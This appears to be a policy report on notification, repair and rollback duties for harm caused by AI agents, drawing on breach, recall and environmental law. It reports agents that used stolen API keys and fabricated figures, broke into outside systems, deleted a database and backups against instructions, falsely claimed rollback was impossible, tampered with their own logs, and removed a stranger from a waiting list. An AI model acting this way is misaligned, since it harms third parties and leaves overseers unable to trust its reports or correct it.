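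The GDPR's processor rule is a better starting point than its rules for the organisation in charge, because it requires the party that knows about a breach to tell the party that can act on it. A similar rule for agents would require a developer or deployer that finds an unauthorised or mistaken change in someone else's system to tell the owner without undue delay. The notice could consist largely of entries from the action inventory: which account the agent used, when, which records it changed, what they contained before and whom to contact. Limiting the duty to such changes would mean that a supplier doesn't get a notice for every order the agent placed correctly. If the developer can't identify the owner, or there are thousands of them, a public notice listing the addresses and account names the agents used would at least let owners search their logs for them.

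### What OpenAI has promised

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the voluntary framework it had promised after the wiki story. Any employee can flag a case. Safety staff then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, a case should be published within six business days if it needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties, have no fixed timetable.

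According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI put the Hugging Face incident in the slowest reporting category of its framework. Under the older laws, by contrast, a threat to outsiders shortens the deadline. A full public account of a complicated intrusion does take time, and OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of its own alert in July, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so again. Separating a quick private notice to the affected system's owner from the slower public report would take little extra work.

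OpenAI released six reports with the framework, on cases going back to October 2025. In one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model that was asked to find earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use) and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. The keys' owners needed to know so they could replace them. A general report would help them only if it identified the service, or if OpenAI also wrote to them.

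Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also been slow, reporting similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI wants its criteria to become an industry standard and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. But it admitted some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

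Sometimes an outside tester learns of an incident before the developer does. OpenAI described two incidents in which outside testers' setups let its models reach the public internet. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. In the other, the security firm Irregular ran a test whose made-up target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the site, then found and used credentials for running it. Irregular told OpenAI, and the affected third parties were also told, though OpenAI did not say when or cite any legal deadline. A notice duty that applied only to developers would not cover the testers, who had the first evidence in both cases.

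### Do notices help the people who get them?

The best-known evidence comes from identity theft. American states adopted breach laws at different times, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare states with and without a law in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and controlled for fixed differences between states and for national trends. They found that adopting a law cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version with data up to 2006 found a reduction of just under 2%.

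That is a real but modest benefit, and the complaints data are imperfect because many victims never complain and few know how a thief got their details. A notice may also prompt complaints from people who would otherwise have missed the theft, which would hide some of the benefit. The study doesn't show whether the laws worked because people acted on their letters or because companies improved their security to avoid sending any.

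Studies of the letters suggest that the first explanation is weak. In *You 'Might' Be Affected* (2019), Yixin Zou and colleagues found that 97% of 161 breach notices were difficult or fairly difficult to read, and that many played down the chance that the recipient was affected. Peter Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 Americans breaches that had exposed their email addresses, and the participants had been unaware of 74% of them. Companies may not have sent notices for all of those breaches, so the 74% reflects the whole notification system and not just the letters.

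A RAND Corporation survey by Lillian Ablon and colleagues (2016) is more encouraging. Of 2,038 American adults, 26% recalled receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Of those, 44% had already heard of the breach from another source, but 62% accepted free credit monitoring when a company offered it. People seem to act on a notice when it offers something easy to do.

Notices about agents could get better results than these. The recipient will often be an organisation that runs the damaged system and can repair it, whereas someone whose Social Security number has been stolen can do little except watch for fraud. The notice would also be much more specific. A supplier told that "our agent changed these 20 orders at 14:10, and these were the previous quantities" can correct the orders. The evidence on letters is a reason not to copy the usual breach letter for individual customers, who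 would need a short notice that states what is wrong in their record and how to correct it.

### Does a duty to report encourage hiding?

Companies that must report what they find may conceal it or avoid looking for it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. People who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information.

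General Motors is an example of the second problem, failing to find out. The ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers knew about the stalling by the mid-2000s but classed it as a customer convenience issue, so the five-day deadline for reporting safety defects did not start to run. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, which misled later investigators. According to the company's 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, some staff knew by spring 2012 that the fault could stop airbags from deploying. GM began the recall about 20 months later, in February 2014, and it grew to 2.6 million cars.

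Uber concealed a data breach even though nearly every US state already had a law requiring companies to notify the people affected. In late 2016 hackers copied data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 American driver's licence numbers. Uber paid them $100,000, presented the payment as a reward for finding a security flaw, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. It told the public a year later, under a new chief executive.

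Neither case shows that companies would be more open without a duty. Uber disguised the payment because silence was illegal. Without a breach law it could have kept quiet, much as OpenAI did about the wiki. The duty also let the states punish Uber, which paid them $148 million. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing federal investigators and concealing a felony. The cases are more useful as lessons in how to design the duty, and the older laws offer three remedies.

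The first is a penalty for reporting late that is separate from any penalty for the harm. Failing to report a chemical release can bring up to three years in prison, or five for a repeat offence. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that under the GDPR, failing to give notice can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, on top of any fine for poor security. The size of the penalty also matters. GM's fine for its late defect report was $35 million, which was the legal maximum at the time but equal to about two hours of its revenue. Congress tripled the maximum the following year.

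A simple calculation shows how large the fine has to be. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company *C* in lost business and claims, and that if it stays silent there is a probability *p* that someone finds out, in which case it pays *C* and also a fine *F*. Reporting costs *C*, while silence costs *p*(*C* + *F*) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if

*F* > *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*

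If *C* is $50 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine has to exceed $200 million. If the chance is 50%, it only has to exceed $50 million. Making discovery more likely can therefore allow much smaller fines. This is a strong reason to impose notice duties on several parties, such as the developer, the deployer and the tester, since each would know that another might report first. Protecting employees who report also makes discovery more likely. CERCLA bars companies from firing workers who give information to the government, and the Labor Department can order their reinstatement. In the wiki case, OpenAI employees spoke to Reuters without any such assurance.

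The calculation leaves out companies that avoid learning what happened. The CPSC's 10-day rule is more useful for them because it presumes a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, so the company gains nothing from ignorance. For AI agents, the presumption could cover anything in the logs that the developer or deployer holds.

The second remedy is to protect those who report promptly. CERCLA bars prosecutors from using a release report, or evidence derived from it, in a criminal case against the person who made the report, except for perjury or a false statement. The company remains liable for the cleanup. The CPSC has tried a similar approach, a working model that shielded participating firms from civil penalties if they reported according to agreed objective criteria (Arnold & Porter, 2008). Protection like this doesn't harm victims if it leaves their claims for repair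 intact.

The third is confidential reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA programme that removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within 10 days. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA for different kinds of worker, and suggest that AI may need separate systems for learning and for accountability. A confidential channel would suit near misses, such as an agent that tried to enter a hospital's network and failed.

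Keeping a developer's report to the regulator confidential is much harder to defend once an agent has changed someone's records. American product law generally bars the Consumer Product Safety Commission from releasing a company's hazard report until there is a recall or a similar formal step, so parents can go on using a product that both the maker and the regulator suspect is dangerous. The owner of an affected system should therefore get a direct notice even when the developer's report stays private, and that notice should not count as evidence against the developer in a criminal case.

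## Repairing or reversing the effects

Once the owners of the affected systems know what an agent did, someone has to repair or reverse the effects. Of the three older bodies of law, recall law has the most detailed rules on remedies, including which ones a company must offer, who pays, and how the regulator monitors the work. But those rules are about fixing the dangerous product itself, whereas a cleanup after an agent has to repair the effects of what it did.

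### What a company must do in a recall

A recall begins by keeping more units from reaching buyers. CPSC's *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021) tells companies to stop making and shipping the product, have retailers stop selling it, and work out how many units are at each stage of distribution. CPSC's *Recall Checklist* adds that they should contact anyone due to receive a shipment already in transit. For cars, the federal statute on GovInfo bars dealers from delivering a new vehicle under recall until it is repaired. Rental companies have 24 hours to stop renting out affected cars, or 48 if the notice covers more than 5,000 of them.

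The company must then offer a remedy at its own expense. An American carmaker may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair but has not fixed the car adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law presumes that it has taken too long, and it must replace the car or refund the owner. The carmaker must also have a plan to reimburse owners who paid for the repair themselves shortly before the recall. Owners have no right to a free remedy if the vehicle was first sold more than 15 years before the notice.

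European law usually lets the consumer choose between two remedies for a recalled product. The General Product Safety Regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), lets a company offer just one only if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. A refund must be at least the price the consumer paid. If a repair or replacement takes too long or causes significant inconvenience, the consumer can always demand a refund. The company pays for shipping and must collect products that are not portable.

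While this work is under way, the company reports its progress to the regulator, monthly for household goods and quarterly for cars. The reports are only useful if someone checks that they arrive. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) looked at recalls of consumer products that closed between February 2016 and May 2020. Only 61% of the firms submitted their monthly reports more than three-quarters of the time, and the commission did not centrally track which firms were late.

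The commission also rewards speed. CPSC explains that under its Fast Track programme, a company that stops sales immediately and can start a consumer recall within 20 working days avoids a preliminary finding by staff that its product is a substantial hazard. A similar arrangement could work for AI agents. A company that started repairs at once could avoid a formal finding of fault, provided that the people affected kept their right to sue.

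### Software updates as a remedy

Some recalls don't require consumers to return the product. The commission's handbook includes "updating" a product among the safety measures that companies should call a recall. The EU regulation lets a company ask consumers to do the repair themselves if they can do it easily and safely, and lists software updates among the things the company must then supply. In 2022 Tesla recalled more than 50,000 cars whose software let them roll slowly through stop signs, and fixed them with an over-the-air update.

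An update can reach almost every connected unit, including those whose owners would have ignored a letter. But updating a faulty billing agent would not recover refunds it had already issued.

### How many recalled products get fixed

Regulators measure a recall by its completion rate, the share of recalled units that are repaired, replaced or refunded. In the mid-2010s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the average for vehicles at about 75%. At a workshop in July 2017, staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission gave an overall rate of about 65% for household products. That figure included units still in factories, warehouses and shops, which are easy to pull back. For units that consumers had already bought, the rate was about 6%.

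These figures are old, and they average over large differences between recalls. Federal law now requires the vehicle agency to publish a yearly list of recalls, with the number of vehicles in each and the percentage repaired, once the manufacturer has filed eight quarterly reports.

Recalls correct a much larger share of cars than of other products in consumers' hands, because manufacturers can use registration records to find owners, a car is worth repairing, and dealers are equipped to do the work. Few people register a toaster, and many would rather replace it than post it back. The 6% understates how much danger the recalls removed. As GAO points out, consumers may throw away a cheap product after hearing of the recall. They are then safe from it, but the company cannot count the unit as corrected.

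A company cleaning up after an agent will probably see the same pattern. It can correct records in its own database without waiting for anyone, but if it asks customers to log in and check their details, many will not, even if the mistake could cost them money. By default, the company should therefore make every correction it can itself and ask customers only when it needs information or a decision from them.

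### Why American courts will not supply the duty

American companies recall products mainly because a statute or a regulator requires it, and judges have mostly refused to create the duty themselves. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the case law, would make a seller liable for failing to recall only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly.

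In 1993 the Kansas Supreme Court accepted that a manufacturer may have to warn owners about a danger it discovers after the sale, but declined to make it recall or refit the product. In 1995 the Michigan Supreme Court also refused to require recalls or refits, in a case about a metal-bending press. Courts that refuse usually reason that agencies and legislatures are better placed to weigh the cost of recalling thousands of machines, and that manufacturers might hesitate to improve a product if every improvement obliged them to refit the old ones. Some courts, notably in California, have let juries decide whether a careful manufacturer would have refitted its product.

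Someone whose records an AI agent has damaged may be able to sue for money. But in most states, a developer that learns its agent has been corrupting customers' databases would probably have no judge-made duty to fix them. A broader principle of tort law does require people whose conduct has created a continuing risk to take reasonable care to reduce it. That principle covers physical harm, however, and a wrong discount in a billing system causes a financial loss.

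The rule on voluntary recalls could discourage developers from repairing records, because a developer that does the repairs badly may take on liability it would have avoided by doing nothing.

The judges' reasons are weaker for AI systems that run on the developer's own servers. The developer does not have to track down thousands of old machines, and it may hold the best record of what the agent did. A court might eventually accept that difference. Until one does, courts are unlikely to read a repair duty into a requirement that only covers stopping the agent, and legislators who want that duty will have to write it in.

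### How rollback works

The simplest way to make an agent's change reversible is to copy the record, file or whole disk before the agent changes it. Rollback then means writing the copy back. Chan and colleagues cite existing software that runs a language model's commands and can return to a previously saved state.

With staging, an agent writes its changes to a draft, and they reach the live system only when a person or an automatic check approves them. Coding agents usually work this way already, proposing edits to a separate copy of the code that a reviewer can merge or reject. A draft is easy to discard, but staging covers only what goes through the draft. Shi and DiFranzo note that a review before merging comes too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or a command has exposed a secret.

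When neither a saved copy nor a draft will help, the remaining option is a compensating action. Database engineers have used this approach since the 1980s for long operations that they cannot reverse in one go. Before anything runs, they write a second step to offset each step, such as a cancellation for a booking or a refund for a payment. The original action stays on record, so a customer's bank statement will show both the payment and the refund. The offset may also be incomplete, for example if the cancellation carries a fee.

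Rollback needs a saved state and access to the changed system. It also requires that no later change was built on the one being undone, as Waghmare and Sufi's test with an edited file showed. Agents have themselves destroyed saved states, so a backup that the agent can delete is poor protection. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. The agent that left car-rental firms without their bookings in April 2026 deleted the software company's database and every backup stored on the same volume in about nine seconds.

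A short program can check for later changes. Call the value before the agent's edit *b*, the value the agent wrote *a*, and the value in the record now *c*. The program then has three cases:

- If *c* = *a*, nobody has changed the value since, and the program can write back *b*.
- If *c* = *b*, someone has already restored the old value, and the program should leave it alone.
- If *c* is anything else, someone has made a later change, and a person has to decide.

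The comparison works much better on single fields than on whole records. Suppose the agent changed a customer's address and a colleague later updated the phone number. Comparing whole records would show a conflict, while comparing fields would allow the address to be restored without losing the new phone number. Even a perfect match does not account for copies in other systems.

### Repairing the billing agent's changes

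The company that stopped its billing agent after six hours now has an inventory of 600 changes. Staff check a sample of the 400 edits to customer records and find errors throughout, so they decide to restore every record and then re-enter the good edits from the inventory. They also find that none of the 60 refunds was due and that the 20 changes in the supplier's system were all mistakes.

The company begins with the supplier, because its goods can leave the warehouse at any moment. The supplier reverses 12 of the changes but has already shipped the goods for the other eight. The company then cancels the refunds still pending and asks the other customers to pay the money back, since charging their cards again without permission would add a second unauthorised payment to the first. It recovers 54 refunds. Six customers refuse or do not reply.

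The program then compares the 400 records. In 370, the agent's value is still in place, and the program restores the old one. Staff have since changed the other 30. In one case, the agent had cut a customer's discount from 15% to 5%, the customer complained, and an employee settled on 10%. Restoring 15% would overrule the employee, but leaving 10% would make the customer pay for the agent's mistake, so someone has to ask whether the employee knew that the 5% was an error.

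The 120 emails cannot be unsent. The company can send corrections, but it cannot make anyone read them.

| The agent's changes | Total | Reversed | Not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to customer records | 400 | 370 | 30, in conflict with later staff changes |
| Refunds | 60 | 54 | 6, not recovered |
| Changes in the supplier's system | 20 | 12 | 8, goods already shipped |
| Emails to customers | 120 | 0 | 120, which the company can only correct |
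| All changes | 600 | 436 | 164 |

The completion rate is 436/600, or about 73%. If the company left out the emails because nobody could have reversed them, it would report 436/480, or about 91%, for the same work. The two rates for household products differ for a similar reason, so a law that asks for progress reports on an agent cleanup should specify the denominator. The obvious choice is every harmful or unauthorised change in the inventory.

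Delay would make the result worse. Suppose the 30 conflicts arose in a single working day, in which staff changed 7.5% of the affected records. If they continued at that rate, the number of records still open to a clean restore after five days would be

400 × 0.925⁵ ≈ 271

The company would then have 129 conflicts to settle by hand instead of 30. It can avoid most of the extra conflicts by doing what a company does first in a recall. As soon as it stops the agent, it can flag the 400 records as suspect and ask staff not to edit them until the program has run. Some customers will have to wait a few hours for changes they have asked for, but that is a small inconvenience compared with settling 99 more conflicts.

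### How often anyone repairs the harm

Most evidence on repair after real AI incidents comes from public databases built on press reports. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two such databases, as they stood in June 2026, into 12 kinds of failure, allowing more than one kind per incident. They classed 42 incidents as having no effective repair, meaning the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain meaningful redress.

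In 22 of the 42 cases, a person took part in each exchange with the AI, and the trouble was usually something it had said. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, accused a German journalist of crimes he had reported on. The claim came down for three days and then reappeared. In the other 20, the agent was working largely on its own, and the trouble was something it had done. One agent removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking service's programming interface. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user.

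The 42 cases are 6% of the total, but this is not the rate at which repairs fail, because the other 653 include incidents where nobody reported whether a repair took place. Wang and colleagues also do not treat their counts as estimates of how common each failure is. Press reports can also be wrong about what is reversible. The study describes Summer Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, although the command in the screenshot Willison reproduced moved mail to the trash.

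An earlier and broader count suggests that repair is unusual. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 AI incidents reported before December 2024. The company or person responsible had made a public statement in 51% of incidents. Only 15% involved any remedy, a category that includes fines and criminal charges as well as compensation, and 6% involved compensation to the people harmed.

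The model was right about 87% of the time when Xiao and colleagues checked a sample against human coders, so the smaller percentages are rough. Private settlements would not show up. Many of the incidents also involved deepfakes, facial recognition or biased software, where there was no earlier state to restore. Even so, the gap between 51% and 6% is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, and it suggests that companies respond to AI incidents mostly by talking about them.

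Public descriptions of agents do not suggest that developers have prepared for much else. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public sources and found only two that clearly described recovery. They rated another 38 as partial. These typically covered local measures, such as restoring a code repository, resetting a test environment or trying the task again. Restoring a repository does not retract a notification that has already gone out, and trying again can do further damage, for example by issuing the same refund twice. Both clear cases were research papers. None of the 17 sources of other kinds, which included technical documentation and governance frameworks, clearly described recovery.

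### The case for requiring rollback in advance

The main argument for a legal duty to build in rollback is that nobody can add it afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that an operation can be undone only if its designers preserved what reversing it would need. Recall law has followed the same logic for decades by requiring manufacturers to put serial or batch numbers on their products before anyone finds a defect.

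Chan and colleagues point out that rollback, unlike agent IDs, helps with malfunctioning agents even if few companies adopt it. The billing company can restore its own database whether or not its supplier can do the same.

Saving the old value of each edited field takes little storage, as the estimate for the action inventory showed, but saving whole machines many times a day takes a lot. Staging mostly takes people's attention. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each of the billing agent's 600 actions, the review would take five hours for a six-hour run, and the company might as well have done the work without the agent. Reviewers who face hundreds of routine requests also start approving them without looking.

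A selective rule would take much less time. The 400 edits stay inside the company's own database, where saved values can reverse nearly all of them. The 200 emails, refunds and supplier changes reach outsiders, and they account for 134 of the 164 changes that the company could not reverse. Reviewing only those 200 actions would take 100 minutes. The reviewer might still miss some errors, but would be checking the kinds of action that are hardest to reverse.

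Staging also makes agents less useful when speed matters. A trading agent that must wait an hour for approval may be worthless, and a customer who is owed a refund would rather have it now. Reversibility can also cause problems for the other party. Chan and colleagues note that online merchants would find it harder to predict demand if buyers' agents could undo orders at unpredictable rates. A supplier that has bought materials for an order needs to know when the order is final. A rule could set a short cancellation period, after which the agent's owner has to negotiate or pay.

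Easy reversal might also create what economists call moral hazard. Developers would have less reason to prevent mistakes and users would have less reason to watch their agents, while whoever runs the rollback service would bear the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance, with premiums and deductibles, as one answer. Recall law has a simpler one, which is to make the responsible company pay for the remedy. If agent developers had to do the same, they would save money by preventing mistakes.

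A general rollback mandate would also be hard to write, because some effects cannot be reversed. An agent that controls a robot may injure someone, and restoring a saved state would not undo the injury. A workable rule would be narrower. Before letting an agent take a given kind of action, the company running it would need a saved copy that the agent cannot reach, a delay before the action takes effect, or a compensating action prepared in advance. A person would have to approve any action that has none of these safeguards. This rule would not have stopped the emails or the supplier changes in the example, but it would have forced the company to consider them before giving the agent access.

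### Entering other people's systems

Many of an agent's effects are in systems that belong to someone else, and a duty to repair does not include permission to enter them. Giving developers standing access would itself be a security risk. An affected company may also have good reasons to refuse a sincere offer of help from the firm whose agent has just broken in.

American recall law lets one party do the repairs while another pays for them. Dealers repair recalled cars, and the carmaker must reimburse them fairly, provided that they tell customers about open recalls and the franchise agreement requires them to do so. For agents, the owner of the affected system would make the changes, using the inventory supplied by the company responsible, and that company would reimburse the owner. Carmakers must also plan to repay owners who have already paid for a repair. A similar rule for agents would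 help people like the DseWiki moderator, who had done most of the work before anyone explained what he was cleaning up.

A platform may be reluctant to reverse a transaction for a stranger because it sees no benefit in doing so. US federal law offers a precedent by giving credit card holders the right to dispute fraudulent charges. A similar right for agent errors would let the victim send a request with the inventory entry attached, and would require the platform to restore the earlier state or explain its refusal. Platforms would need protection against false requests, since fraudsters could otherwise use the procedure to cancel genuine payments.

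### Letting an agent do the repairs

DseWiki's moderator spent tens of hours deleting by hand what agents had posted at machine speed, which is a strong practical reason to use agents for cleanup too. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this, using 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. In each task an agent had already caused harm, for example by posting a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. The agent then had either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm.

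The study compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two arrangements in which it drafted ten repair plans and a second model chose one. In one arrangement, the second model followed written criteria, such as speed and avoiding new harm. In the other, it had learned from 1,130 human comparisons of repair plans. Human judges then compared the resulting repairs in pairs. The study estimated that judges would prefer repairs chosen by the trained model to the unaided agent's repairs 67% of the time. For repairs chosen using the written criteria, the figure was 61%. The gain was largest with the 15-step limit.

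These figures measure which repair people preferred, so a preferred repair could still be incomplete. The tests also assumed that something else had already detected the harm, which is often the hard part in practice, and they ran inside a simulated computer that the agent could control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. But even a better model cannot retrieve goods that have already left on a supplier's lorry, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible.

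Their data on human preferences are at least as useful for drafting a law. Two people independently rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In general, the raters favoured fast, narrowly targeted fixes over thorough ones, but they were onlookers, and someone whose own bank details are in the wrong channel might well want thoroughness. Since people disagree this much about what a good repair is, the European recall rule, which lets the affected person choose between remedies, looks like the better model.

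The agent that caused the damage may be able to help repair it, since it may still hold the context of what it was trying to do. But it may also be wrong about the damage, or hide it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The business's founder, Jason Lemkin, later reported that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had tampered with the logs of their own actions. Giving such an agent write access again to make repairs would also give it an opportunity to remove evidence.

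Using a fresh copy of the same model is only a partial solution. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker built on the same model, with the same context, can share the blind spots of the agent it checks. It is safer to preserve the logs first, keep the original agent switched off, and at most ask it for information. Much of the repair needs no AI, since the program that restored 370 of the billing company's records only had to compare three values. A different agent could draft the 120 corrections and propose a settlement for each of the 30 conflicts. It should have access only to the records on the list, and the owner of each system should approve its changes before they take effect.

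## Deciding when a cleanup is finished

The company that stopped its billing agent has reversed 436 of the agent's 600 changes and would probably like to end the cleanup. Whether it should stop there depends on what counts as finished. Officials who clean up contaminated land have argued about this question since the 1980s, and their rules are far more detailed than those in recall or breach law.

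### Emergency work and the lasting remedy

CERCLA divides a cleanup into two kinds of work. Removal actions deal with immediate dangers, such as by carting off leaking drums or supplying bottled water. Remedial actions take longer, cost more and aim to make a site safe permanently. Superfund spending on a removal action is normally limited to one year and $2 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, these limits stop officials from running a whole cleanup as an emergency and so bypassing the detailed study and public comment that a remedial action requires. The limits don't apply to a responsible party that pays for its own removal action.

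### How clean is clean enough

Officials take many of their cleanup standards from other laws. A remedy must meet the federal and state environmental requirements that are "applicable or relevant and appropriate" to the site. Groundwater that people might drink, for instance, normally has to meet the limits set under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Officials can waive one of these standards on six grounds, including that meeting it is technically impracticable or would create a greater risk than another remedy.

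The Code of Federal Regulations sets a target range for cancer risk when no other law sets a limit, or when a site has so many contaminants that the separate limits don't protect people well enough. The added lifetime risk should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and officials start from the stricter figure. At the looser figure, 10,000 people exposed all their lives would have at most about one extra case of cancer. In its guidance, EPA treats 1 in 10,000 as an approximate boundary and asks officials to justify any work at a site where the risk is already within the range.

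Several remedies may meet the standard, and officials compare them using nine criteria.

| Role in the decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Every remedy must pass | Protection of health and the environment; compliance with the borrowed standards, or a waiver |
| Officials weigh these against each other | Long-term effectiveness; reduction of the waste's toxicity, mobility or volume through treatment; short-term effectiveness; ease of carrying out; cost |
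| These may change the choice | Acceptance by the state; acceptance by the community |

Cost matters only among remedies that pass the tests in the first row, so a low price can't justify a remedy that leaves a well poisoned. EPA publishes its preferred remedy, takes comments for at least 30 days, and then records its decision and reasons.

Many remedies leave some waste in place, perhaps under a layer of clay. Officials then rely partly on land-use controls, such as a deed that forbids drilling wells. These controls cannot be the only remedy unless active measures are impracticable. If the remaining waste makes unrestricted use of the land unsafe, EPA must review the site at least every five years and can order more work if the remedy is failing.

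Taking a site off the National Priorities List is a separate decision that requires the state's agreement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, EPA puts its evidence in a public file near the site, answers every significant comment, and announces the deletion in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

### Are Superfund cleanups too slow and too strict?

EPA has deleted only a minority of the more than 1,600 sites it has listed, and Love Canal took 21 years to come off the list. Critics are right that this is slow, but the number of deletions understates progress, because a site can be safe for its neighbours years before it is deleted, while pumps are still cleaning the groundwater. Under EPA's rules, officials should also divide large sites into "operable units" when that would reduce serious risks sooner.

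The other complaint is that the standards are too strict. In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, described a New Hampshire site where one company refused to pay $9.3 million for the last part of a cleanup. The site was a swamp where no children played, and its soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days.

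This complaint has some force. Cost cannot excuse a remedy from the basic standard, so an unrealistic assumption about who will be exposed can force a very expensive cleanup. But the rules let officials take account of how people are likely to use the land, waive a standard that is impracticable, and reject a remedy whose cost is out of proportion to its benefit. Officials must also consider taking no further action. The sensible response to Breyer's example is to set the standard by the site's realistic use, and the same approach would work for damaged records.

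### Losses that a cleanup does not make good

Cleaning a river does not bring back the fish that died while it was polluted, so CERCLA also makes responsible parties liable for damages for injured, destroyed or lost natural resources, such as fish, wetlands and groundwater. Federal, state and tribal officials act as trustees for the public and must spend the money they recover on restoring or replacing those resources, or on acquiring equivalent ones.

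The EU's Environmental Liability Directive, adopted in 2004, sets out how to work out the equivalent. Its annex on remedies, published on EUR-Lex, describes three kinds of remediation for damage to water, protected species and habitats:

- Primary remediation returns the damaged resource to its baseline, or towards it. The baseline is the condition it would have been in if the damage had not occurred.
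- Complementary remediation provides something similar, possibly at another site, if the resource does not fully recover.
- Compensatory remediation makes up for the interim loss, which is what nature and the public go without until the recovery is complete.

The European Union's *Environmental Liability Directive* (2013), a guide to the law, gives an invented example. Acidic water from a factory kills 75% of the plant life in a 10-hectare wetland, which recovers on its own in five years. The guide puts the interim loss at 21.6 units. It leaves the details to a training handbook, but a simple schedule produces the same figure. Suppose that plant life is 75% below the baseline in the first year, 60% in the second, and so on down to 15% in the fifth, and that each year's delay reduces the weight of a loss by 3%. The interim loss is then

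10 × (0.75 + 0.60/1.03 + 0.45/1.03² + 0.30/1.03³ + 0.15/1.03⁴) ≈ 21.6

To make up for this, the factory's owner improves a nearby wetland by removing exotic plants. Each hectare improved is worth 15.5 units over the life of the project, so the owner has to improve 21.6/15.5 = 1.4 hectares. At an assumed €50,000 a hectare, that costs €70,000. If the damaged wetland took ten years to recover, the interim loss would be about 38 units by the same method, so the owner has a reason to speed up the recovery.

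The directive also lets the authority end the work once no significant risk remains and the cost of going further would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. For contaminated land, it requires only the removal of significant risks to health, with no complementary or compensatory work.

The directive would not help most victims of an AI agent, because it excludes personal injury, damage to private property and economic loss. *Who is liable for environmental harm?* (2025), by the EEB, a network of environmental groups, attributes the directive's limited use partly to this narrow scope. But the directive's method of working out an equivalent is useful whenever someone has lost something that cannot be given back.

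### The lost place on the waiting list

The waiting-list case that Wang and colleagues recorded dates from April 2026. An Australian man was using OpenClaw, the software that had trashed Summer Yue's email, to book fitness classes, and he was fourth on the waiting list for a full class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that the booking software never checked whose reservation a user was cancelling, and it removed the person in first place. The agent could not undo this, because the software did check identity when someone joined a list. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end, and nobody appears to have contacted them.

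Accounts differ on what the man had asked for. The Next Web reports that the agent had already cancelled the reservation when he asked whether it could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked first. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), notes that he had not explicitly approved the removal. The story depends heavily on his own account, and he has since deleted his blog post about it and declined a BBC interview, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

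The agent could not restore the place, but the gym's staff could presumably have restored it by hand until the class began. The most useful step would have been to tell the gym immediately who had been removed. The man had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw, which may protect future customers but does not help the stranger.

Once the class was over, the stranger could only be given an equivalent. Under the directive, the preferred equivalent is of the same type, quality and quantity, which here would be a place in the next similar class. The stranger had lost a good chance of a place. If the first person on the list gets in six times out of ten and a class costs $30, that chance was worth $18. A guaranteed place the following week would more than make up for it, even with the delay.

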